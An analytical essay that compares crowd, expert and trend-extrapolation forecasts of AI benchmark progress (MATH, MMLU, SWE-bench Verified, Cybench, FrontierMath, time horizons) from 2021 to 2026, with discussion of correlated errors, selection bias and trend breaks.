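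n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between the errors on two questions. The denominator is how many times larger the variance of the average error is than it would be with independent questions. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls it the design effect and uses it to work out how many extra students a study needs when it assigns whole seminar groups, not individuals, to a teaching method.

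For five benchmarks with ρ = 0.6, the effective number of independent questions is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. If the error on a single question has a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of five independent errors has a standard error of 5.4 points, but with this correlation it is 9.9. Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps, since twenty would count as 1.6 questions and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

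The value of 0.6 is an assumption, because published correlations measure how similarly benchmarks rank or score models rather than how similar forecasters' errors are. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 in *Benchmark correlations* and warns that comparing models from very different years raises such correlations. Zhu found an average of 0.79 on a newer leaderboard and cites a study of an older leaderboard in which controlling for model size lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.48. Five benchmarks would count as 2.3 independent questions if ρ were 0.3, and as 1.2 if ρ were 0.8.

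A comparison between a curve and a crowd depends on how the differences between their errors correlate across benchmarks. A surprise that makes both forecasts 10 points too low doesn't change which is more accurate. The effective sample size may therefore be higher than 1.5, though a curve that predicts faster progress than the crowd does will tend to be more accurate on all five benchmarks or less accurate on all five.

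This also makes the winner of a one-year contest look better than they are. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a contest whose questions all depend on who wins an election. A contestant who treats one outcome as certain has a better chance of coming first than one who reports honest probabilities. In a benchmark contest, someone could do the same by assuming that a much better kind of model will arrive. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that one event can't decide the whole contest. Two separate years with five benchmarks each would count as about three independent questions, twice as many as ten benchmarks from one year.

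### Which benchmarks people ask about

People mostly write forecasting questions about benchmarks that are hard, popular and still unsolved. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, looked for tests that were difficult, easy to check and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but they favor some forecasting methods. The persistence forecast does worse on such benchmarks than it would on a list that included nearly solved ones. Developers also work harder on popular benchmarks, so a method that does well on them may predict too much progress on obscure ones.

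Choosing questions after the results are known can bias the comparison. Suppose forecasters predict a rise of 20 points on each of ten new benchmarks. Six rise by 30 points and become famous, while four rise by 5 and are forgotten. The average rise is 20 points, as predicted, but an analyst who later studies only the famous six will conclude that forecasters underestimate progress by 10 points.

Using only questions that have already been resolved can cause a similar bias. An analyst who collects resolved questions in 2026 will include "Will any model score 90% before 2030?" only if the answer is yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred this way. They advise using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed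 by the time of the test.

A better way to choose benchmarks is to apply a rule to the information available on the cutoff date. The rule might include every benchmark on one public site that had at least three records and a frontier score between 5% and 90%. Benchmarks that developers later abandoned would stay on the list, and their last published record would count as the final score if the question's rules allow it.

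## The test on MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2024

The forecasting contest funded by Steinhardt's group allows a fair comparison on MATH and MMLU because its questions, deadlines and crowd forecasts all came before the results. It opened on Hypermind in August 2021, with a deadline on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. It also covered adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can still recognize images slightly altered to fool it, and Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognize actions in short videos.

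Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger prizes for later deadlines. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. The first entries closed at the end of September 2021, nine months before the first deadline.

### The first round, to June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
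| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was slower than they expected only on adversarial CIFAR-10.

Forecasters could not extend a trend over time on MATH because the benchmark had only one record score, the 6.9% from its own paper. They could only extrapolate from model size. Minerva, which set the June 2022 record, had 540 billion parameters. Extending the two GPT-2 results to that size gives 10% with a straight line and 12% with a logit line. Both are slightly worse than the crowd's forecast, even though they rely on knowing the winning model's size in advance.

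MMLU was hardly better, with GPT-3's 43.9% as the only few-shot record. The leaderboard also listed 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, with a date 77 days later. A straight line through those two scores reaches 90% by June 2022, 22 points above the actual score. Its slope mostly reflects the difference between two kinds of model rather than eleven weeks of progress.

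The persistence forecast missed by 43.4 points on MATH. On MMLU it missed by 13.6 points if the starting score is the 53.9% of the GPT-3 version with extra training, and by 23.6 if it is the few-shot 43.9%. The crowd did better on both benchmarks, but it may not have on adversarial CIFAR-10, where the persistence forecast would have been more accurate if the record in August 2021 was already above 62.8%.

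The crowd won on MATH only because Google published Minerva's score on the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been 6.9%, so the persistence forecast would have been exactly right and the crowd's forecast 5.8 points too high. This is a good reason not to rank two methods on one benchmark at one date.

In 2021 the same forecasters also predicted MATH scores of 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early, and the forecast for 2023 was 49 points too low. Still, the crowd had expected faster progress than Steinhardt, who found the 52% surprising and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. Planned Obsolescence found no similar advance predictions by other machine learning researchers, so the first round can't show whether experts in general would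 have done better or worse than the crowd.

### The second round, to June 2023

By July 2022 MATH had two records and MMLU had three, enough to fit a trend to each. All the forecasts in the table date from that month or use only scores that were public by then. The damped line is a straight trend whose slope shrinks by a tenth every month (φ = 0.9).

| Forecast | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error | Average miss |
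|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.3% | −19.3 | 67.5% | −18.9 | 19.1 |
| Logit line | 88.0% | +18.4 | 82.1% | −4.3 | 11.4 |
| Straight line | 83.2% | +13.6 | 82.6% | −3.8 | 8.7 |
| Damped line | 68.0% | −1.6 | 75.4% | −11.0 | 6.3 |
| Steinhardt's trend, not slowed | 85.1% | +15.5 | 89% | +2.6 | 9.1 |
| Steinhardt's trend, slowed | 71% | +1.4 | 85% | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 | 3.9 |
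| Metaculus crowd | 74% | +4.4 | about 82% | about −4 | about 4 |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 | 9.7 |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | | **86.4%** | | |

GPT-4 was behind both results. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, the figure that also settled Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, and a version with extra training on mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH. (The Metaculus page also shows a median of 86.6%, which is much too accurate to be a July 2022 forecast. It probably dates from after GPT-4's release in March 2023.)

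On MATH, every extrapolation that assumed a constant pace predicted far too high a score. The record score rose by 2.9 points a month up to June 2022 and by 1.6 points a month over the next year, about 55% of the earlier pace. Steinhardt had guessed that the pace would fall to 60%. Only a guess between about 46% and 65% would have given a more accurate forecast than his final median.

The same correction was less useful on MMLU, where progress sped up. The record rose by 18.9 points in the year, compared with the 14.4 that Steinhardt's pace implied. His slowed trend was accurate only because it started from his combined Chinchilla and Minerva score of 74.2%. It would have missed by 8 points if it had started from the actual record. The damped line also did worse on MMLU, where it was the least accurate of the purely mechanical forecasts apart from persistence, after being the most accurate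 of them on MATH.

All the trend fits in the table beat Hypermind on MMLU. Hypermind missed by 13.9 points, the damped line by 11, and the straight line and the logit line by about 4. In October 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, already above the median that Hypermind's forecasters had given for the following June.

Across both benchmarks, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd each missed by about 4 points on average, the damped line by about 6, the straight line by about 9, and Hypermind by about 10. The damped line's average miss is about the same with φ = 0.95 but rises to 12 points with φ = 0.8, putting it last. Steinhardt's slowed trend, before he adjusted it, did best. His adjustments moved the forecast away from the result on both benchmarks, though two cases are too few to say that adjusting was a mistake.

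The ranking also depends on a rule about training data. The researchers who set the MATH record had another result about 10 points higher, which they got by choosing better among many attempted solutions, but it didn't count because they had trained on data that the question's rules excluded. If the rules had allowed it, the answer would have been about 80%. The straight line would have missed by less than 4 points on each benchmark and beaten every other forecast in the table, including Steinhardt's and Metaculus's.

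Two benchmarks are very little evidence, and the same model set both records. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, two benchmarks provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent questions.

Steinhardt's written reasoning shows that some of his accuracy on MATH was luck. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he roughly divides the gain since Minerva into 8 points from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 from a larger model, 4 from a better balance of model size and data, and smaller effects. In 2022 he had expected the largest gain, also 8 points, to come from better selection among attempts, which the rules excluded. The gain from training happened to make up for this, though when he predicted that better step-by-step reasoning would help, he was probably thinking of better prompts rather than extra training.

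Comparing the distributions gives much the same result as comparing the medians. The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so neither would have surprised him. The MMLU logit line, the only trend fit with a usable interval, had an 80% range of 71% to 90%, which contained the result. The MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. On MATH, though, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than he had, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the answer.

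### Width limits and old forecasts

Hypermind's limit on the width of a distribution can explain why an interval missed the actual score, but it explains little of the error in the median. On the first MATH question, a bell curve centered on 12.7% would have needed a standard deviation of 23 points for its 90% interval to reach the actual score of 50.3%. That curve would also have put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. For MMLU, a standard deviation of 6.3 points would have been enough.

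Eli Lifland, who had forecast below the crowd on both benchmarks, came to a similar conclusion about his own forecasts. He thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A separate forecast with higher pay and no such limits was also too low. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that accepted any distribution. In 2022, Minerva scored 50.3%, which was already at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast.

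Old forecasts may have hurt Hypermind more in the second round. Hypermind had accepted forecasts for June 2023 since August 2021, and a commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* asked whether the results included entries that nobody had updated, but got no answer. Metaculus could not have had this problem on MATH, because its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva came out.

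A rough calculation shows how much outdated forecasts could matter. If a fifth of Hypermind's forecasts were outdated and all of them were lower than the current ones, the overall median would be at the 37.5th percentile of the current forecasts, since (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.375. If the current forecasts were distributed like Steinhardt's, this would lower the MATH median from 73% to about 68%, more than halfway to Hypermind's 64.1%. It would lower the MMLU median from 82% to between 79% and 80%, still far above Hypermind's 72.5%. About 39% of the forecasts would have to be outdated to lower the MMLU median even to 74%.

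So stale forecasts could plausibly explain much of the gap between the two crowds on MATH, but probably not on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters also had until 14 August to react after Steinhardt wrote publicly on 17 July that their MMLU median looked too low.

Updating the forecast affected accuracy much more than the choice of method did. The crowd's MATH forecast for June 2023 rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% after Minerva, and its error fell from 49 points to less than 6. No two methods in the July 2022 table differ by that much.

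### The third round, in 2024

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts for 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts on AI or other global risks. Over four stages, participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and competed for prizes for the best explanations (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views on long-term risks much.

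The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to the results models actually achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score would be much smaller. If so, all three results were above both groups' medians, but the experts were only mildly surprised. The MATH result was at about the experts' 79th percentile and the superforecasters' 91st. The experts gave the results two to three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

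The group of experts was probably very small. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, one or two unusually optimistic people could have produced much of the experts' lead.

The superforecasters still did better than Steinhardt had feared. In August 2023, before the questions resolved, he compared their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus, which gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 25% chance that the MATH result would. Judging by the probabilities in the table, neither happened. The corresponding chances for the experts were 30% and 15%.

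The MATH record kept rising quickly. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, asked what the best score would be by the end of 2024, and it turned out to be 94.8%. The tournament experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and Steinhardt's was 80.7%, so both were 14 to 15 points too low.

When the trend fits from July 2022 are extended to the end of 2024, the logit line is more accurate than the damped line, reversing their order in 2023. The straight line reaches an impossible 133%. The logit line, which was 18 points too high for June 2023, gives 99% and misses by less than 5 points. The damped line, which missed by less than 2 points in 2023, gives 74% and misses by 21 because its slope fades almost to nothing. The logit line's success is partly automatic, since any curve near 100% will look accurate once a benchmark is almost solved. But the damped line's error shows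 that a slowdown that works well for one year can be much too strong for two and a half.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, compared the forecasts with two simple rules on all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. One rule predicted no change, and the other extrapolated the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have been slightly better than the no-change forecast, but there was no sign that it beat the trend extrapolation.

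That is the broadest test of trend extrapolation against human judgment in the three rounds, but only some of its questions were about AI. The others covered topics such as hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. No-change forecasts do well on such questions, but on MATH and MMLU a no-change forecast was the worst in the July 2022 table.

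## The test on agent and research benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

The survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 allows a second comparison, on benchmarks where AI models write software, break into programs and operate computers. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demos, collected the forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering the data, Binksmith and colleagues counted 421 respondents, who could skip any question. The organizers recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. In the final days, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, urged readers to take part.

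The respondents were mostly young AI professionals. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. On most of the benchmarks, the respondents did not overestimate progress, although a group like this might be expected to.

Three of the five benchmarks also have a mechanical forecast for almost the same date. Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 by extending the trend in Elo ratings and converting the result to benchmark scores.

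### Three benchmarks with both kinds of forecast

The table shows the survey's medians, the curve's high-elicitation forecasts (for RE-Bench there was only a low-elicitation one) and the persistence forecast, which repeats the survey's starting score. Errors are in brackets, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Persistence | Crowd | Curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
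| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (−25.9) | 88% (+7.1) | 87% (+6.1) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% (−47) | 62% (−20) | 66% (−16) | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 (−0.52) | 1.1 (−0.03) | 0.73 (−0.40) | 1.13 |

Dividing the RE-Bench errors by the estimated ceiling of 1.67 makes them roughly comparable with percentages. On that scale, the crowd missed by an average of 10 points across the three benchmarks, the curve by 15 and the persistence forecast by 35. But the crowd's whole lead comes from RE-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, the curve missed by 11 points on average and the crowd by nearly 14.

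The persistence forecast did worst even with more recent starting scores. The SWE-bench Verified record had risen to 62% during December 2024, and o1 had already scored 45% on Cybench. Starting from those scores reduces the forecast's errors to 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 points on Cybench.

The RE-Bench comparison is biased against the curve because Pimpale and colleagues used scores that METR had obtained with little elicitation effort. The best of those scores was 0.51, while the survey listed a record of 0.61. On the other two benchmarks, the paper's low-elicitation forecasts were 54% and 55%, each about 27 points below the eventual record. The RE-Bench miss, at 24% of the ceiling, is about what one would expect from a low-elicitation forecast.

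A high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench would probably have been closer, but it's hard to say by how much. Better elicitation raised the forecast by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 11 on Cybench. Shifts of the same size, measured as a share of each benchmark's ceiling, would have put the RE-Bench forecast between 0.91 and 1.28.

Most of the survey's ranked respondents also had access to newer information than the paper's forecasts used. The newest model in the paper's data was the 17 December version of o1, released three days before OpenAI announced o3, and about two-thirds of the ranked respondents answered after that announcement. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench but too high for SWE-bench Verified.

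The paper also gives two figures for SWE-bench Verified, 87% in its abstract and results and 85% in its list of contributions. Both are closer to the result than the crowd's 88%, but only by 1 to 3 points. Differences this small, on three benchmarks from a single year, aren't enough to tell which method is better.

### The predicted dates

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would reach a high score on each benchmark.

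| Score | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The record score on RE-Bench passed 1.0 about a year early, since it was already 1.13 at the end of 2025. Models also passed 90% on Cybench early. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that frontier models solved 93% of Cybench problems. The article's newest figures for other benchmarks are from early 2026, so models probably passed 90% near the start of the interval or before it.

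The date when the SWE-bench Verified score passed 90% is harder to check. VentureBeat reports a rise from 60% to "near 100%" in one year, but the record was 80.9% at the end of 2025. The "near 100%" figure may be relative to a human baseline rather than a share of the 500 problems.

All the paper's date distributions had a longer tail on the late side, so they gave more probability to long delays than to very early arrivals. Both predicted dates that can be checked were too late.

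### Trend fits for OSWorld and FrontierMath

Pimpale and colleagues did not forecast scores on the survey's other two benchmarks, but one can fit a simple trend to the scores that were public at the time.

GPT-4 set the first OSWorld record, 12.24%, when the benchmark came out in April 2024. OSCAR, a system built on GPT-4o, held the record of 24.5% when the survey opened. If these records date from 15 April and 30 November, the logit of the record score rose by 0.84 in 229 days. Another 396 days at that pace add 1.46, which gives 58% for the end of 2025. A straight line through the two scores gives 46%.

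The result was 72.6%. The crowd's median forecast of 60% was 13 points too low, and the logit line's forecast was 14 points too low. This near tie depends on the date of the second record. Moving that date back by five weeks raises the logit forecast to 68% and the straight-line forecast to 52%.

Choosing the wrong ceiling would have caused a larger error. A forecaster might have capped OSWorld scores at 72.4%, the share of tasks that computer science students completed. The logit line would then have given a forecast of only 52%, while the best model ended the year slightly above the students' score.

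On FrontierMath, extrapolating from two records set close together gave forecasts that were far too high. The best score was 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024, and o3 raised it to 24% about six weeks later. A straight line through those two scores gives about 220% for the end of 2025. The logit line stays below 100%, but it reaches 50% in the first half of January 2025 and 99% in March. The actual score at the end of the year was 40.7%.

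The fit treats a jump between two kinds of model as a steady pace. Before o3, FrontierMath had only one record, so a mechanical forecaster would have had to use persistence (2%) or borrow a pace from another benchmark. Applying the OSWorld pace to o3's 24% gives 56%, which is 15 points too high. Persistence from 24% is almost as accurate, at 17 points too low.

The crowd's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because low forecasts made before o3's announcement happened to offset overly optimistic ones made after it. Epoch AI reported that the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. These errors are probably in percentage points, because o3's score of 24% had already beaten the early median, which would make the two medians roughly 10% and 50%. If a third of the forecasts came from before the announcement, as in the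 survey's overall ranking, and nearly all of those were below 40%, the combined median would be at only the 25th percentile of the later forecasts, since (0.50 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.25.

A second, much smaller crowd on Metaculus forecast the same questions, with 8 to 15 people on each of the four below.

| Benchmark | Survey | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
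| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts missed by 10 points on average and Metaculus's by 12. Excluding FrontierMath, Metaculus was more accurate, with an average miss of 7 points compared with the survey's 13.

### What the written explanations show

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI compared the explanations with the forecasts. On RE-Bench, extrapolation seems to have helped. Respondents who relied on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the forecast a naive guess. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that developers would optimize for this kind of task, that reasoning models suited it, and that its fast feedback would help.

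The survey also gave respondents human scores for comparison. In eight hours, the median expert scored 0.66 on RE-Bench and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The crowd's forecast of 1.1 therefore implied that models would go from about the median expert's score to near the 90th percentile in a year. A curve fitted only to model scores doesn't use this information.

On Cybench, many respondents didn't extrapolate. They wrote that the tasks looked hard, without explaining how that led to a particular number. Epoch AI thinks the two main reasons for the 20-point miss were this way of forecasting and the belief that developers would hide high scores.

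Failing to extrapolate probably explains less of the miss than this suggests. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and their forecast was only 4 points higher than the crowd's. A direct fit to their data, which were published after the survey closed, would also have been uncertain. In their simple setup, the record rose from 2.5% for GPT-3.5 to 5%, 15% and then 20% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line fitted to the logits of all four records rises by 0.86 a year. Applying that pace to the same Claude model's best public score of 35% gives 60% for the end of 2025, slightly below the crowd's median. Leaving out GPT-3.5 nearly doubles the pace, to 1.66 a year, and raises the forecast to 80%.

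GPT-3.5's score represents one solved task out of 40. A forecaster could reasonably keep it, because it was a record, or drop it, because one success may be luck. That single decision changes the forecast by 20 points, as much as the crowd's entire error. (The final score is also slightly uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, so a full run of 40 would have given 80% or 82.5%.)

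On SWE-bench Verified, respondents used trends but overestimated how much further scores would rise. Some expected scores to approach 90% soon because they thought 72% was on the steep part of the S-curve, but it is already past the steepest part of a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%. Going from 72% to 88% requires the logit to rise by 1.05, about twice as much as it rose over the year. The 72% also came from o3's best of five attempts, which the survey's rules didn't accept. Other respondents started from the 55% that the survey had listed before o3, which probably kept the median from being even higher.

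Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what made OSWorld's tasks hard. Optimists saw mainly engineering problems that developers could solve with more time and effort. Pessimists thought the tasks needed visual skills, which language models often lack. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because models can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though probably few people knew that at the time.

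Detailed knowledge of a benchmark could also mislead forecasters. An Epoch AI researcher thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath, partly because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so models that could solve most of those would score close to 75%. In practice, the levels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

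The respondents judged their own uncertainty better than the forecasters in most of the studies described earlier.

| Benchmark | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |

The average is 81%, though most respondents gave no valid interval. The OSWorld share may date from before the correction of its final score.

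### Individual forecasters

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey, ahead of almost everyone else, even though her errors were mostly in one direction. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged herself "somewhat too bullish" on benchmarks, with forecasts that were too high on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record a week after she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024.

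Three people from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, also did well. The group reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, where the median respondent was too cautious. Vollmer's worst benchmark forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench. All three of these forecasts were too optimistic.

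*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the record was still 4 points lower at the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls the actual progress surprisingly slow. The crowd, the extrapolated curve and some of the best individual forecasters all overestimated scores on this benchmark, so comparing their predictions would not have revealed the error.

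Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better overall, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

### The standing for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with a deadline of 25 January. The year has not ended, so every comparison here is provisional.

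Cotra published forecasts on some of the same questions, and traders bet on others. At some point in February or later, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. Prices on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median doubling time of 3.9 months.

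The latest time horizons in the table come from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The starting scores for FrontierMath and the index come from *What will happen in 2026*.

| Measure | December 2025 | Trend for the end of 2026 | Human forecast | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | about 170 | 169 (Cotra), 174 (Manifold) | at least 166 |
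| Longest 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | under 20 hours | 24 hours (Cotra) | up to 27 hours |
| Time horizon doubling time | | | 3.9 months (Manifold) | 3.6 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 40.7% | about 85%, from the index | 80% (Cotra) | 87% on the corrected version, in June |

The index has stayed very close to its trend. It had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so by September 2026 it should have reached 154 + 15.5 × 9/12 = 166. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. Cotra's forecast nearly matched the trend, while Manifold's traders expected faster progress. Two newer models have since scored higher, and either forecast could still prove closer to the final value. Manifold's rules let the resolver adjust that value for the changes Epoch AI has made to the index.

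Time horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and by early March even that looked too low to her. Public models have since reached up to 27 hours, which is within her range of 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 hours (80th percentile). However, METR measured this on new, harder tasks, so it isn't quite comparable to her forecast.

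Other forecasters were slower to expect this pace. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked what length of task models would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of December would take 1.2 doublings in more than eight months, or about one every seven months. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours by then.

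The FrontierMath forecasts are hard to grade because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark during the year. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 82.5% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, about 32 points above the same model's record on the old version. Cotra's forecast of 80% looks slightly too low for the corrected version, but models probably could not have reached 80% on the old one.

The problem is even clearer on Tier 4. The record there was 18.8% in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Manifold's traders had given a 4% chance to a score of at least 90%, and whether that forecast was badly wrong depends on which version counts.

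Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks, five she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and five she thought 20% likely. In August, she estimated on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, with several systems getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Game playing and game design were slightly ahead. Video and organizing events, such as a child's birthday party, were roughly on schedule.

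## When a new way of building models breaks the trend

An extrapolation can fail even if the forecaster chose the right curve, ceiling and test setup, because developers may start building models differently before the deadline. This can cause a trend break, a lasting change in the level or slope of progress. Google's Minerva caused one on the MATH benchmark in 2022, and reasoning models caused them on many benchmarks from late 2024.

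### How a break defeats a fit

Suppose the record on a benchmark is 20% and its logit rises by 1 a year. Without a break, the score will be 40% after one year and 65% after two. Now suppose a new training method immediately adds 1 to the logit but leaves the pace unchanged. The score will be 65% after one year and 83% after two. If the method instead doubles the pace, the score will also be 65% after one year, but 93% after two.

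The first year's result therefore can't show whether the break was a one-time jump or a steeper slope. A line through the starting score and the first-year score projects the steeper slope forward, so if the break was a one-time jump, the next forecast is 10 points too high. But if the slope has changed, forecasts from a line fitted mostly to scores from before the break fall further behind every year.

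A break can also make a forecasting input useless. Training compute was a reasonable measure of developers' effort while nearly all the computing went into training, but reasoning models also use a lot of compute to answer questions. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, was not a reasoning model and has an index value of 2.09 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The much smaller o1-mini, a reasoning model released in September 2024, has 2.16. A curve fitted to training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher. Pimpale and colleagues think release date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it doesn't have this weakness.

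Finally, a break can change how benchmarks relate to each other. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has improved models most at coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. A new model may therefore do better at mathematics than an older model with the same index value. If the difference is 0.5 on the logit scale, the new model will score 62% where a conversion fitted to older models forecasts 50%.

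### Minerva in June 2022

Google's researchers built Minerva by training their language model PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that web scrapers often removed. Minerva also used majority voting, submitting the most common answer from many attempts. The table shows the MATH scores from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022).

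| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The score rose 43.4 points from the old record of 6.9%. Moving to the largest PaLM model accounts for 1.9 of those points, training on mathematical text for 24.8, and voting for 16.7.

The paper gives no separate figure for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps before answering. PaLM probably had the same prompt. If so, its 8.8% already includes the benefit of reasoning in steps, and that benefit must have been small without the mathematical text. But the benefits probably overlap, since voting works best when a model can reach the right answer in several ways.

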